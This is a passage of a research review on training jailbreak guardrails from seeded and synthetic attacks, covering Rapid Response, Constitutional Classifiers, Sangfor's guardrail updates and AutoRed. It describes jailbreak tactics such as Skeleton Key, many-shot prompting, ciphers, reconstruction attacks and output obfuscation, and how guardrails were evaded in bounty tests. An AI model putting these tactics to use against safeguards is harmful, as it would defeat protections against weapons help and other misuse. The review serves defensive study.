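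Fixed prompts also understate the danger from an attacker who can adapt after failed attempts. With up to 60 tries per request, the 150-strategy version of DARWIN got past the 50-strategy guardrail on 84% of HarmBench requests. Rainbow Teaming found a similar difference between its old attacks and those from a second search.

### ReSI: new attacks after every round of training

*ReSI* describes a system that applies the same cycle to chat models. In each round, three attack methods rewrite requests from WildJailbreak to find weaknesses in the current model. The methods are DARWIN; MAGIC, the trained attacker from Wen and colleagues; and JailbreakSkill, which refines reusable attack instructions after failures. The system keeps only attacks that produce a clearly harmful answer.

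An AI agent then tries different combinations of attack data and training methods on a small scale and scales up the promising ones. A new version replaces the old one only if it is safer and scores no more than three percentage points below the original model on both answering harmless requests and following instructions. The next round of attacks targets the new version. If no candidate passes, the process stops.

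The table shows the attack data used for each accepted update. The last column gives the attack success rate (ASR) of X-Teaming, which adapts its attack over several messages and which the team kept out of training.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | X-Teaming ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | WildJailbreak, DARWIN | JailbreakSkill | none | 80.5% → 17.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | WildJailbreak, DARWIN | MAGIC | none | 100% → 27.7% |
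| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | WildJailbreak | JailbreakSkill | DARWIN, JailbreakSkill | 98.7% → 37.7% |
| Safin-1 | WildJailbreak | none | none | 64.8% → 43.4% |

The average fell from 86.0% to 31.4%. GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of four leading models tested for comparison, scored 56.7%. X-Teaming spreads its attacks over a conversation, so the improvement probably reflects more than memorised wording.

The gains are much harder to attribute to the evolved strategies, because no experiment trained the same model with and without DARWIN's attacks while keeping everything else equal. Safin-1 improved by about 21 percentage points without DARWIN data, using only WildJailbreak prompts. The other three models improved more, but they also had more rounds of training and started with higher ASRs. For Qwen, training with MAGIC alone produced the same X-Teaming score as the full system. For Ministral, MAGIC alone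 reached only 78.6%, so the wider search for data and methods made a large difference.

One small trial compared sources more directly. With equal training budgets, the team trained the same version of Qwen separately on data from JailbreakSkill, MAGIC and A3, a method that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones. H-CoT, an attack that interferes with a model's written reasoning, succeeded on 16% of requests after training on JailbreakSkill's data and on 30% after training on either of the others. The test had only 50 requests, so the difference is seven answers. The team also used H-CoT results to choose between some versions of the models, so the final scores are not independent evidence of protection against new attacks.

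For all four models, the process stopped because no further candidate passed the checks. At that point, X-Teaming still succeeded against 17% to 43% of its targets. The three attack methods may have run out of useful examples, or further training may have reduced helpfulness too much. The published results don't show which happened, and only the first would be a reason to look for new human seeds.

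## Anthropic's classifiers: from one observed attack to a thousand variants

Rainbow Teaming and DARWIN search for attacks before users find them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed instead that some attacks will always get through, and tested how well a developer could block a new jailbreak after seeing it work once. Their method gives that one example to a generator, which writes up to 1,000 variants for training a guardrail. Three of these researchers later worked on Constitutional Classifiers, the guardrails Anthropic developed for its Claude models. Anthropic builds the training data for those guardrails starting from written rules about harmful content, and uses known attacks mainly to disguise the examples.

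### How one attack becomes 1,000

Suppose the restaurant's staff discover that the chatbot gave away the sauce recipe in a story about an old cook. They show the customer's prompt to a generator, which describes the trick and uses it to ask for another secret, such as the supplier list. They repeat this with other secrets until they have 1,000 prompts, and train a guardrail to block them.

Peng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, as the generator. They told it to summarise the strategy in the example, then write a new prompt with the same strategy and structure for a different harmful request. They also wrote the first words of each of the model's answers to make it less likely to refuse.

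This generator is given the complete attack, while WildTeaming's works mostly from a tactic's name and definition. An odd layout or unusual phrase is therefore more likely to carry over into the variants this generator writes.

The team used the variants to train Llama Guard 2, which checked prompts before they reached the chatbot. Six strategies produced about 6,000 jailbreaks, and the team added an equal number of ordinary prompts from WildChat. After training, they set the guard's threshold so that the system refused about as many harmless prompts as before.

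### Six strategies, each in two versions

The observed attacks came from six published strategies, which the team applied to 100 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. The team used other requests from the same list for two tests. The in-distribution test repeated the six strategies. For the out-of-distribution test, the team changed each one, as an attacker might after finding that the original no longer works.

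| Strategy | How it works | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A model revises a prompt until it works | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the chatbot to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks for a cooperative opening |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot complying | Uses more examples |
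| Crescendo | Approaches the topic gradually over several messages | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses Morse code instead of the original codes |

After one example of each strategy had been observed, retraining the guard lowered the attack success rate by 99.6% on the in-distribution test and by 93.6% on the changed versions. These figures are averages over GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

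### Five ways to use the variants

The team compared five defences, all of which used the same variants.

| Defence | How it uses the attacks and variants | Performance on changed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains Llama Guard 2 on them | Best of the five |
| Regex | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes search patterns that match their text | Much worse than on the original versions |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on their embeddings | Much worse than on the original versions |
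| Guard few-shot | Adds the five most similar ones to the guard's instructions | Smaller decline than regex or embedding |
| Defence prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a reminder to attach to the user's prompt | Sometimes better than on the original versions |

All five increased the system's refusals of harmless WildChat prompts, and the fine-tuned guard increased them the least. Peng and colleagues point out that this guard had been trained on other WildChat prompts, which probably helped.

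The search patterns did surprisingly well on the original versions, cutting the ASR more than 15-fold after one example per strategy. A search pattern can only match text, so attacks from the same published method must share a lot of wording or formatting. The 99.6% figure is therefore weak evidence that the fine-tuned guard had learned the idea behind each strategy. The 93.6% figure is better evidence, because the search patterns did much worse on that test.

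### What amplification added

To measure the effect of amplification, the team combined the two tests and again started from one example per strategy. The fine-tuned guard had an average ASR of 12% without variants and about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per strategy. Because the team repeated the original examples to make the training sets the same size, the improvement must come from what the variants contain.

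This counts against the flattening prediction, at least for a team with very few seeds. Even if Llama wrote all the variants in a similar style, the guard learned far more from them than from repeated copies of the original attack.

But the variants contain new harmful requests as well as new wording. A classifier trained on a tactic with only one request can't easily learn whether to block the tactic or the request, so much of the benefit may come from the new requests. Pasting 1,000 requests into the original prompt without rewording it would have separated the two effects. The experiment also doesn't show whether a team with 25 real examples of each strategy would gain as much from amplification.

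The other defences benefited less from amplification. It roughly halved the ASR for the search patterns and the embedding classifier. Without variants, the defence prompt did better than the fine-tuned guard, but adding them hardly improved it.

The team tried generators with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard was about 40% lower with the strongest generator than with the weakest, but the improvement wasn't steady across the models in between, and the other defences gained little. One possible reason for the uneven results is that safety training makes some generators less likely to write jailbreaks. Another is that a generator may happen to write in a style close to that of the test attacks. For the fine-tuned guard, writing more variants helped much more than using a stronger model to write them.

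### Variants that lost the harm

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that many variants did not stay faithful to the original. In the two failures they show, the generator kept the trick but lost the harmful request. An encoded request for help breaking into a network became a muddled question about secure access. In the Skeleton Key example, a request for a bomb became a request for a device that warns people of an emergency.

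The paper describes no filter for such failures, so the guard was probably trained on them as jailbreaks. The harmless half of the training data was ordinary prompts. Few of these would be disguised, so the guard may have become overcautious, like the WildJailbreak models trained without harmless lookalikes. The WildChat test could easily miss this overcaution, since very few people ask a chatbot about Morse code.

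### What the out-of-distribution test leaves out

Every attack in the out-of-distribution test is a variant of a strategy that the guard was trained on. In the restaurant example, this is like testing the guardrail with misspelled stories about the old cook. That wouldn't show whether the guardrail can stop a customer who states a deliberately wrong recipe for the chatbot to correct. A simple check would have been to train on five of the strategies and test on the sixth, but the paper reports no such test.

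Some of the variants are also very close to the originals. Many-shot jailbreaking could not get past Llama Guard 2 at first, so the team added an identical sentence to every example, claiming that the message was safe. A classifier that learns to recognise this sentence can block the attack however many examples it contains.

The team seems to have generated the test attacks in advance, so PAIR could not revise its prompts against the retrained guard. As with Rainbow Teaming's held-out prompts, this probably makes the results look too good.

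The seeds also differ from those a developer would find in real conversations. Researchers devised the six methods, but programs produced the prompts, and in PAIR a model also chose the tactics. A real user's jailbreak might be harder to summarise, and a developer would first have to notice it. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can detect harmful answers after the model has sent them. They warn that the approach may be inadequate when a single answer could cause serious harm.

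### Constitutional Classifiers: starting from rules

With weapons of mass destruction, a developer can't wait for the first successful attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built guardrails to stop people without expertise from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps, so the team focused on universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field.

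The researchers had first tried training a model to refuse attacks that had worked in red teaming. In preliminary experiments, the protection did not reliably carry over between settings, such as from ordinary text to code. The paper gives no figures for this, but the result suggests that a model trained on a collection of successful attacks may not generalise from them.

The new method starts with a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. It lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful, for example, and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. A model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule and generate more data without waiting for examples of misuse.

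The team trained two classifiers on this data. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. Including data based on the harmless rules improved the classifiers' ability to catch attacks by more than 40%, probably because it helped them distinguish harmful content from harmless content.

### Where the known attacks come in

Human tactics enter the training data after the model has written the basic questions and answers. Sharma and colleagues then expand these by translating them, paraphrasing them, varying the chatbot's standing instructions and applying jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Only the jailbreak techniques are explicitly based on attacks, though attackers also use translation to get around refusals. The team withholds some details for security reasons, so it isn't clear which jailbreaks it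 used or who invented them.

The team also tried automated red teaming, in which a model read descriptions of known techniques, outlined a long attack and then wrote the messages. Successful attacks served as examples for later attempts. When the team used this data, it made up less than 2% of the training set, including the harmless questions added for balance. They left it out of the version meant for practical use because the harmless questions were too similar to the harmful categories. Human tactics therefore entered that version's training data mainly through the jailbreak techniques in the augmentation step.

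Many of the automated attacks produced answers that did not address the original question, and training on those attacks made the classifiers worse. The team therefore kept an attack only if its answer overlapped enough with the one an unguarded model would give. A similar check might have helped Rapid Response.

Adding more kinds of augmentation generally made the classifiers better at catching attacks. The team used a quarter of the usual amount of training data throughout this experiment, so the improvement seems to come from greater variety rather than extra examples. This fits DARWIN's results with a growing pool of strategies.

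The team also tested the classifiers on 5,681 attacks that used techniques not included in the augmentation step. Some came from published research and others from Anthropic's own red teaming, including attacks designed to beat classifiers. Sharma and colleagues report that the guarded chatbot blocked more than 95% of held-out attacks, while the chatbot alone blocked 14%.

This is stronger evidence for the coverage prediction than Rapid Response provides, because the test includes some new techniques, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The team chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak dataset, which may have slightly inflated the results. The answer classifier also has an advantage on unfamiliar attacks because it doesn't receive the prompt. If an attack gets the chatbot to write a plain description of how to make a weapon, this classifier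 can flag the description regardless of the trick used.

### What people found in the first generation

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get it to answer ten questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

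None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports contained such answers to more than six questions. When graders required full detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all of their reports.

However, this early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would make it useless as a product. The later version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. According to Anthropic, it reduced the success rate of synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The human testers never attacked that version, so the results don't show that either version was both robust and practical.

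The most successful participants mostly rephrased questions to sound innocent or drew out very long answers that happened to contain enough of the facts on the grading list. Sharma and colleagues think these methods exploited the grading more than they defeated the classifiers. None of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks that leave the harmful request in plain view, such as many-shot jailbreaking. Training the classifiers on known techniques may have pushed participants towards prompts that hardly looked like jailbreaks.

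In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight levels. The Decoder reported that someone passed all eight within six days, after participants had spent about 3,700 hours and sent 300,000 messages. Nobody had yet passed every level with the same strategy. Anthropic has since acknowledged that a bug bounty participant found one universal jailbreak. The 2025 paper reports none, so the participant probably found it in the public challenge or a later programme.

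### Attacks that more data couldn't fix

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing revealed two kinds of attack that the first generation handled badly. Reconstruction attacks scatter the pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, such as computer code, and have the chatbot put them together. In output obfuscation, the chatbot disguises its answer, for example by using harmless names for dangerous chemicals.

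In the restaurant, a customer could ask the chatbot to replace each ingredient in the recipe with the name of a footballer. A classifier that is given only the answer would receive a list of footballers. Training it on 1,000 similar answers wouldn't help much, because it needs the customer's message to recognise the recipe.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore used an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt. It needed no special training data, since an ordinary prompt classifier trained on the usual synthetic examples also worked well in this role. The human attacks were valuable here because they exposed a design flaw that generating more variants would not have fixed.

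These attacks also make the chatbot less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer. The loss varies enough that an attacker could probably find a version that reduces the chatbot's capability less.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old system, so the team looked for cheaper designs. In the next version, a small classifier checked everything and passed suspicious conversations to a larger one. The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple classifier whose input is the numbers Claude computes internally as it writes. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combined the scores from both.

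The table compares the four systems. An attack is high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Test queries | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
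| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, but one such attack is too few to measure its advantage precisely. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four, so finding only one could be luck. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. That difference is harder to explain by chance, although the questions, rewards and guarded models also changed between tests.

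The zeros in the table depend on who tested the systems. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming.

### How the newer system uses human attacks

Cunningham and colleagues also used human attacks to adjust and test the classifiers. In the system that runs two classifiers in sequence, they set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal red-teaming data. They compared the probe with other classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming. The best probe missed about 1.4% of these attacks.

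They included only exchanges from people whose attacks had never been used to train a classifier. This implies that Anthropic trains classifiers on some attacks from other people, but the paper doesn't say how many or whether a model rewrites them first.

Separating the data by person is a good precaution because attackers often reuse their own templates. If one person's attacks appeared in both training and testing, a classifier could do well by recognising that person's habits. But two people can use the same tactic, so the tactics in the test data may not be new.

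The probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the training data. A probe has far fewer adjustable weights than a full language model, so larger classifiers might still benefit from more examples. Cunningham and colleagues suggest improving the data through automated red teaming. They also recommend regular testing by people, because relying only on synthetic tests can lead developers to tune a system to a narrow set of attacks.

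In June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreak behind the order as potentially narrow and said nobody had found a universal one for Claude Mythos. A count of universal jailbreaks would leave out a narrow one, even one serious enough to prompt a government order.

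## Guardrails updated from attacks seen in live traffic

Some users of a product with a guardrail are already trying to get past it, so the company that runs it doesn't need to recruit attackers. It can use these users' latest jailbreaks to seed synthetic data for the guardrail's next version. How often the company needs a new version depends on how quickly jailbreaks change.

### How fast a fixed detector ages

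In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted reusable templates and voted on them. The team recovered 76 templates from archived copies of the site and used the votes to simulate ten attacks a day. About half of the simulated attackers favoured templates with the most votes, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest. Another 900 jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, whose prompts the team relabelled by hand. The harmless prompts came from WildChat.

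The team fine-tuned a small Llama model to detect jailbreaks, using the first month of data, and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A detector retrained weekly missed only 0.3% in the last month, when both detectors' thresholds flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts.

Retraining needed no new human labels. Each week's detector labelled the following week's prompts, and the team trained the next detector on those labels. This worked as well as having people label everything, but only when the team started with enough human labels. When the team started with one week of human labels instead of a month and retrained every two months, self-labelling did no better than not retraining the detector.

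A detector trained only on jailbreaks from early 2023 still caught 94.5% of those from December, which is good evidence for the coverage prediction. The evidence would be stronger with more templates, because the 76 templates appear about 40 times each on average, so some of December's attacks probably reused templates from the detector's training data.

The detector did badly on a different kind of attack, catching only 10% of successful attacks from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG, a program that adds strings of near-gibberish to a request. Self-labelling can't correct these failures because missed attacks enter the next training set labelled as harmless.

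For these cases, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that tests what a prompt does. In the restaurant example, the monitor would detect that the chatbot had revealed the sauce recipe, replace the recipe in the customer's prompt with other secrets, and check whether the story of the old cook still worked. The real monitor tries ten different kinds of harmful request and reports a jailbreak if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm. It caught 51% of successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of successful GCG attacks. It also flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, so the team suggests using it to alert human analysts.

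### The age of the seeds

A public collection of jailbreaks is already somewhat old when a safety team downloads it. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak communities, found that jailbreaks reached websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family took 109 days to get from Discord to a website, apparently because its users had asked each other not to share it publicly. A company that monitors its own traffic can find a jailbreak as soon as one of its users tries it.

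Old seeds lose some of their value. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, and the methods generally worked less often on newer models. But old seeds are still worth keeping. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), several of the 20 most effective attack templates had been public since at least 2023. Those attacks plant instructions for an AI agent to follow, so they are only loosely comparable with jailbreaks.

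Public seeds can also make a guardrail look better than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 that the researchers had just written. Every guardrail did substantially worse on the new prompts. The new prompts may have been harder, and the guardrails may also have trained on some of the public ones.

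### Sangfor's update cycle

Sangfor, a Chinese cybersecurity company, put a new guardrail into production on 30 March 2026. The guardrail is a version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, that Sangfor fine-tuned on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English. The company's security staff made most of the records. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes how Sangfor updated the guardrail between April and June.

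People usually notice the new threats. Staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customer feedback, internal red teaming, recent papers and security forums, because the company considers automatic detection of new techniques unreliable. The company learns of new categories of harm mainly from customers. A bank, for example, might report that the guardrail allows requests for gambling advice.

A program also searches the traffic for subjects missing from the training data. It gives each conversation x a novelty score, based on the ten training examples closest in meaning:

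$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x' \in N(x)} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\bigr)$$

Here φ(x) is the embedding of x, N(x) is the set of those ten examples, and the cosine measures similarity. The program keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples, each scored against the others. It then groups these conversations by subject and alerts the staff when a group has at least 30. The staff decide whether the group reflects a new harm, a harmless change in what people discuss, or noise.

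Each update starts from at least 30 real examples and a written description of the threat. For classical Chinese, a model turns these into four rewriting rules, which call for archaic grammar, metaphor and allusion, a literary or academic frame, and ornamental phrases. The generator then applies several rules to plain requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones.

The literary or academic frame is a familiar tactic. Either the human examples already used it, or the model already tended to produce it and added it to a new technique. Sangfor applies the framing rule only to some prompts because too much framing can remove the harmful intent.

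For a new category of harm, the generator imitates the examples directly, and all the harmless examples are lookalikes on the same subject, such as advice against gambling. The synthetic examples come from three models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, partly for variety and partly because a single model refuses too many of the requests. Each update produces about 4,000 of them, while Peng and colleagues' Rapid Response generated up to 1,000 from a single attack.

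The filters check each example's format and label against criteria drawn from the staff's description of the threat. For a new technique, they also check that the batch covers all ten of Sangfor's harm categories. The current guardrail then classifies each remaining example eight times. The system keeps every example that the guardrail misclassifies at least once or classifies with an average confidence of 80% or less. It also adds a smaller number of easy examples, with proportionally more from whichever class, harmful or harmless, the guardrail already handles better.

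This selection removed 32% of the synthetic examples for gambling and 44% of those for role play, and the resulting guardrails did about as well as ones trained on the full batches. Much of the amplified data was evidently redundant. But training only on the hard examples lowered the F1 score by about nine points in both cases.

Finally, the system retrains the original Qwen model on all the data kept so far and tests it. The new version is ready for release if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. If the score is below 90, the system generates more data. In other cases, it tries a round of reinforcement learning that penalises missed attacks more than false alarms. After two failures, staff take over.

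### The six updates

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* gives detailed results for six of the threats. "Before" is the F1 score of the previous version on the new threat, and "after" is the score of the version trained on it.

| Version | New threat | Before | After | In v6 | Largest drop on an earlier threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | – |
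| v2 | False claims about which country a place belongs to | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| v3 | Dangerous safety advice | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 0.6 |
| v4 | Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 0.3 |
| v5 | Role play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 0.4 |
| v6 | Requests written as equations | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.8 |

Every update worked against the threat it targeted, with almost no loss of performance on earlier threats. The guardrail also kept its general ability. Its average F1 score on six public benchmarks rose from 85.3 to 86.8, although its score on one of them temporarily fell by four points in v4.

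The scores in the "after" column partly reflect Sangfor's release rule. The company seems to have used them to decide whether a version was ready, so a version that scored below 95 would not have appeared in the table. Versions 1 and 5 scored 92.7 and 93.5 on their new threats before the reinforcement learning. The improvements over the previous versions are still far too large for the release rule to explain.

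The paper reports detection and false alarms separately for only two of the threats. For gambling, the original guardrail caught 42.6% of harmful requests and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones, compared with 98.9% and 1.5% for v4. For role play, the original already caught 97.4% of attacks but also flagged 66.9% of harmless role play, compared with 97.7% and 1.7% for v5. The role-play update therefore barely improved detection. Its benefit came from the harmless half of the data, which had also been essential in the WildJailbreak experiments.

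The paper gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary customer traffic, which can differ greatly from the rate on a test set. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors that use a model's internal signals. One detector, with its threshold set to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts, flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat and 20.0% in WildChat. They also found that adding examples of one kind of attack could make a detector worse at catching others. Sangfor's guardrail avoided this problem on the six threats, probably because each version trains on the data for all the earlier ones.

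### Did one technique help with the next?

Sangfor tested every version on all six threats, including those that version had not yet been trained on. It also used three sets of attacks based on published methods: CC-BOS for classical Chinese, DeepInception for role play and LogicBreak for symbolic logic. These sets contain only harmful prompts, so readers can calculate the share of attacks caught from the F1 score.

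| Version | CC-BOS | DeepInception | LogicBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 70% | 56% |
| v1 (classical Chinese) | **89%** | 75% | 64% |
| v2 (territorial claims) | 85% | 77% | 55% |
| v3 (safety advice) | 95% | 85% | 60% |
| v4 (gambling) | 90% | 80% | 59% |
| v5 (role play) | 87% | **96%** | 63% |
| v6 (equations) | 89% | 94% | **86%** |

Bold marks the first version trained on each technique.

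Changes of 5 to 9 points in detection may simply be chance differences between one retrained model and the next. Detection of the two later techniques rose after training on classical Chinese, by 5 points on DeepInception and 8 on LogicBreak, but the whole gain on LogicBreak disappeared after the next update, on territorial claims. Detection of role play then rose by 9 points after the update on safety advice, which had nothing to do with role play.

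The first five updates, which covered other techniques, raised the share of LogicBreak attacks that the guardrail caught from 56% to 63%. The sixth, on requests written as equations, raised it to 86%. Similarly, on the set taken from Sangfor's own traffic, the F1 score for equations rose from 58.0 to 68.7 over the first five updates and then to 97.0. Any help from the earlier techniques was therefore small. Sangfor repeated all six updates on three other base models but published only the first and last versions of each. The versions in between would help to separate transfer from chance.

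These results fit the view that amplified data protects against new wording better than against new tactics. The guardrail trained on Sangfor's classical Chinese attacks caught 89% of those from CC-BOS, a separate method of writing attacks in classical Chinese. It needed new seeds to do comparably well on role play and symbolic logic. However, the original guardrail already caught more than half the attacks in each set, so its older training data gave considerable protection. CC-BOS also may not be a fully independent test, because Sangfor's staff read recent papers for new techniques and may have based their description partly on that one.

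### Attacks that nobody notices

An update takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the reinforcement learning, and needs about two hours of staff time. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours and produced guardrails that were no better. But these times start when staff confirm a threat, and the paper doesn't report how long each threat had been in the traffic by then. Role play was one of the oldest jailbreak techniques, but no update targeted it until the fifth round.

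Software can easily miss a threat that looks like ordinary text. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that retrains when it detects unusual prompts. In Sangfor's tests, this guardrail never reacted to the territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, and its F1 scores were 18.8 and 70.1, respectively. Sangfor designed its novelty score to find such gaps, but its paper doesn't report how many threats the score found before a customer or employee did.

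A monitor can also look for unfamiliar attacks across several prompts. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes two monitors that compare recent attack prompts with every known attack method and raise an alarm if none fits. The better monitor detected 65% of unfamiliar methods. Adding either one to an existing guardrail raised the share of previously successful attacks sent for stricter review by 7 to 10 percentage points. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that automatically searches for new research on jailbreaks and adds it to the guardrail's knowledge base. This could save staff time, but it can't find jailbreaks that attackers keep private.

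Between April and June, Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the generators could not write well enough. The system also can't yet handle attacks that develop over several messages.

Sangfor chose which six threats to present, and most of the test prompts came from its own traffic. The paper describes these as harmful prompts the guardrail had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged, and says staff wrote some others. The original guardrail can't have made all of these mistakes, because it caught 97.4% of the role-play attacks, but any selection for past mistakes would make the earlier versions look worse. Sangfor has released all nine new test sets, so other researchers can use them to check the guardrails they have access to.

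Sangfor still requires staff to confirm every threat because this protects the system from users who might try to corrupt its training data. The system also needs 30 examples to start an update, so it may never start one for a rare attack, such as a new jailbreak that one person finds and uses only a few times.

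## Attacks generated without human seeds

Seeding depends on people to invent attacks, and a company like Sangfor also has to wait until somebody notices them. A generator that invented its own attacks would avoid the wait and might find attacks that human examples would have steered it away from. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoRed* that prompts generated from seeds stay close to the seeds in meaning, so they reveal only some of a model's weaknesses.

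The seeds that Diao and colleagues describe are mostly plain harmful requests, which methods such as AutoDAN then disguise. A short list of requests limits the attacks' topics, but a team can combine human tactics with any list, as WildTeaming did with requests from GPT-4. The argument is therefore stronger against reusing a standard list of requests than against seeding with human tactics.

### Personas instead of seeds

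AutoRed replaces the list of requests with personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. The method has five steps:

1. Take 200,000 personas that language models wrote from web text.
2. Have the generator, Mistral Large, play each persona and write ten one-line questions that might draw a harmful answer without looking harmful. This gives 2 million prompts.
3. Try 50,000 of them on six small open models. Each prompt scores one point for every model whose answer Llama Guard 2 judges harmful.
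4. Train another model, the verifier, to predict these scores, so that the remaining prompts don't all need testing.
5. Keep the prompts with the highest predicted scores. The Hard set has 820 prompts with a score of 6, and the Medium set has 6,342 with a score of 5. The generator can rewrite the failures and try again.

About one prompt in 270 made it into either set. The verifier is only moderately accurate. When it predicted that a prompt would work on more than half of the six models, it was right 68% of the time.

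The persona stays in the finished prompt. In the restaurant example, a food chemist might ask which ingredient keeps the sauce from separating, and a nurse might ask what in it could cause an allergic reaction. The subjects differ, but both questions use the same tactic, a believable person with a respectable reason to ask. AutoRed uses no seeds, but its designers built this human tactic into every prompt.

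Of 100,000 prompts written with the personas, 373 scored at least 5, compared with 26 of 100,000 written without them. Without personas, Mistral Large tended to write short, blunt requests that models refuse. Some of the gap may come from the verifier, which was trained on prompts with personas and may underrate those without. Still, the result suggests that a generator needs a source of varied material, which here came indirectly from what people had written on the web.

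### What the diversity scores measure

To measure variety, Diao and colleagues compared the embeddings of pairs of texts. For N pairs with embeddings h and h′, the score is:

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(h_i, h'_i)$$

Identical texts score 0 and unrelated texts score close to 1. The team scored prompts against seeds, then against other prompts from the same collection. Among the methods in the table, CodeChameleon encrypts requests and places them in computer code, and GPTFuzzer mutates jailbreak templates that people wrote.

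| Method | Distance from seeds | Distance between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon | 0.745 | 0.291 |
| GCG | 0.776 | 0.470 |
| AutoDAN | 0.783 | 0.501 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.882 | 0.666 |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.908 | 0.652 |
| AutoRed Medium | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| AutoRed Hard | 0.925 | 0.828 |

The distances from seeds provide very little information. AutoRed has no seeds, and Diao and colleagues don't identify the prompts they used instead. Any collection will be far from requests that weren't used to write it. GPTFuzzer does use seeds and still scored higher than AutoRed Medium. GCG's score of 0.776 is also suspicious, because its prompts contain the original requests and should be close to them. The team may have averaged over many pairs in which the prompt was unrelated to the seed.

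The distances between prompts are more useful, and AutoRed clearly leads on this measure. But the other methods' lower scores may not be due to their seeds. Diao and colleagues attribute the low scores of CodeChameleon, AutoDAN and GCG largely to templates and fixed patterns. A method that wraps every request in similar code will produce similar prompts, however varied the requests are.

Song and colleagues also found that embeddings reflect a prompt's subject more than its tactic. By this measure, the chemist's question and the nurse's question are far apart. A seeded method that covers enough subjects can come close to AutoRed's scores. For example, the successful attacks from Zymet and colleagues' random runs had an average similarity of about 0.27, or a distance of about 0.73. The embedding models may differ, so the comparison is rough.

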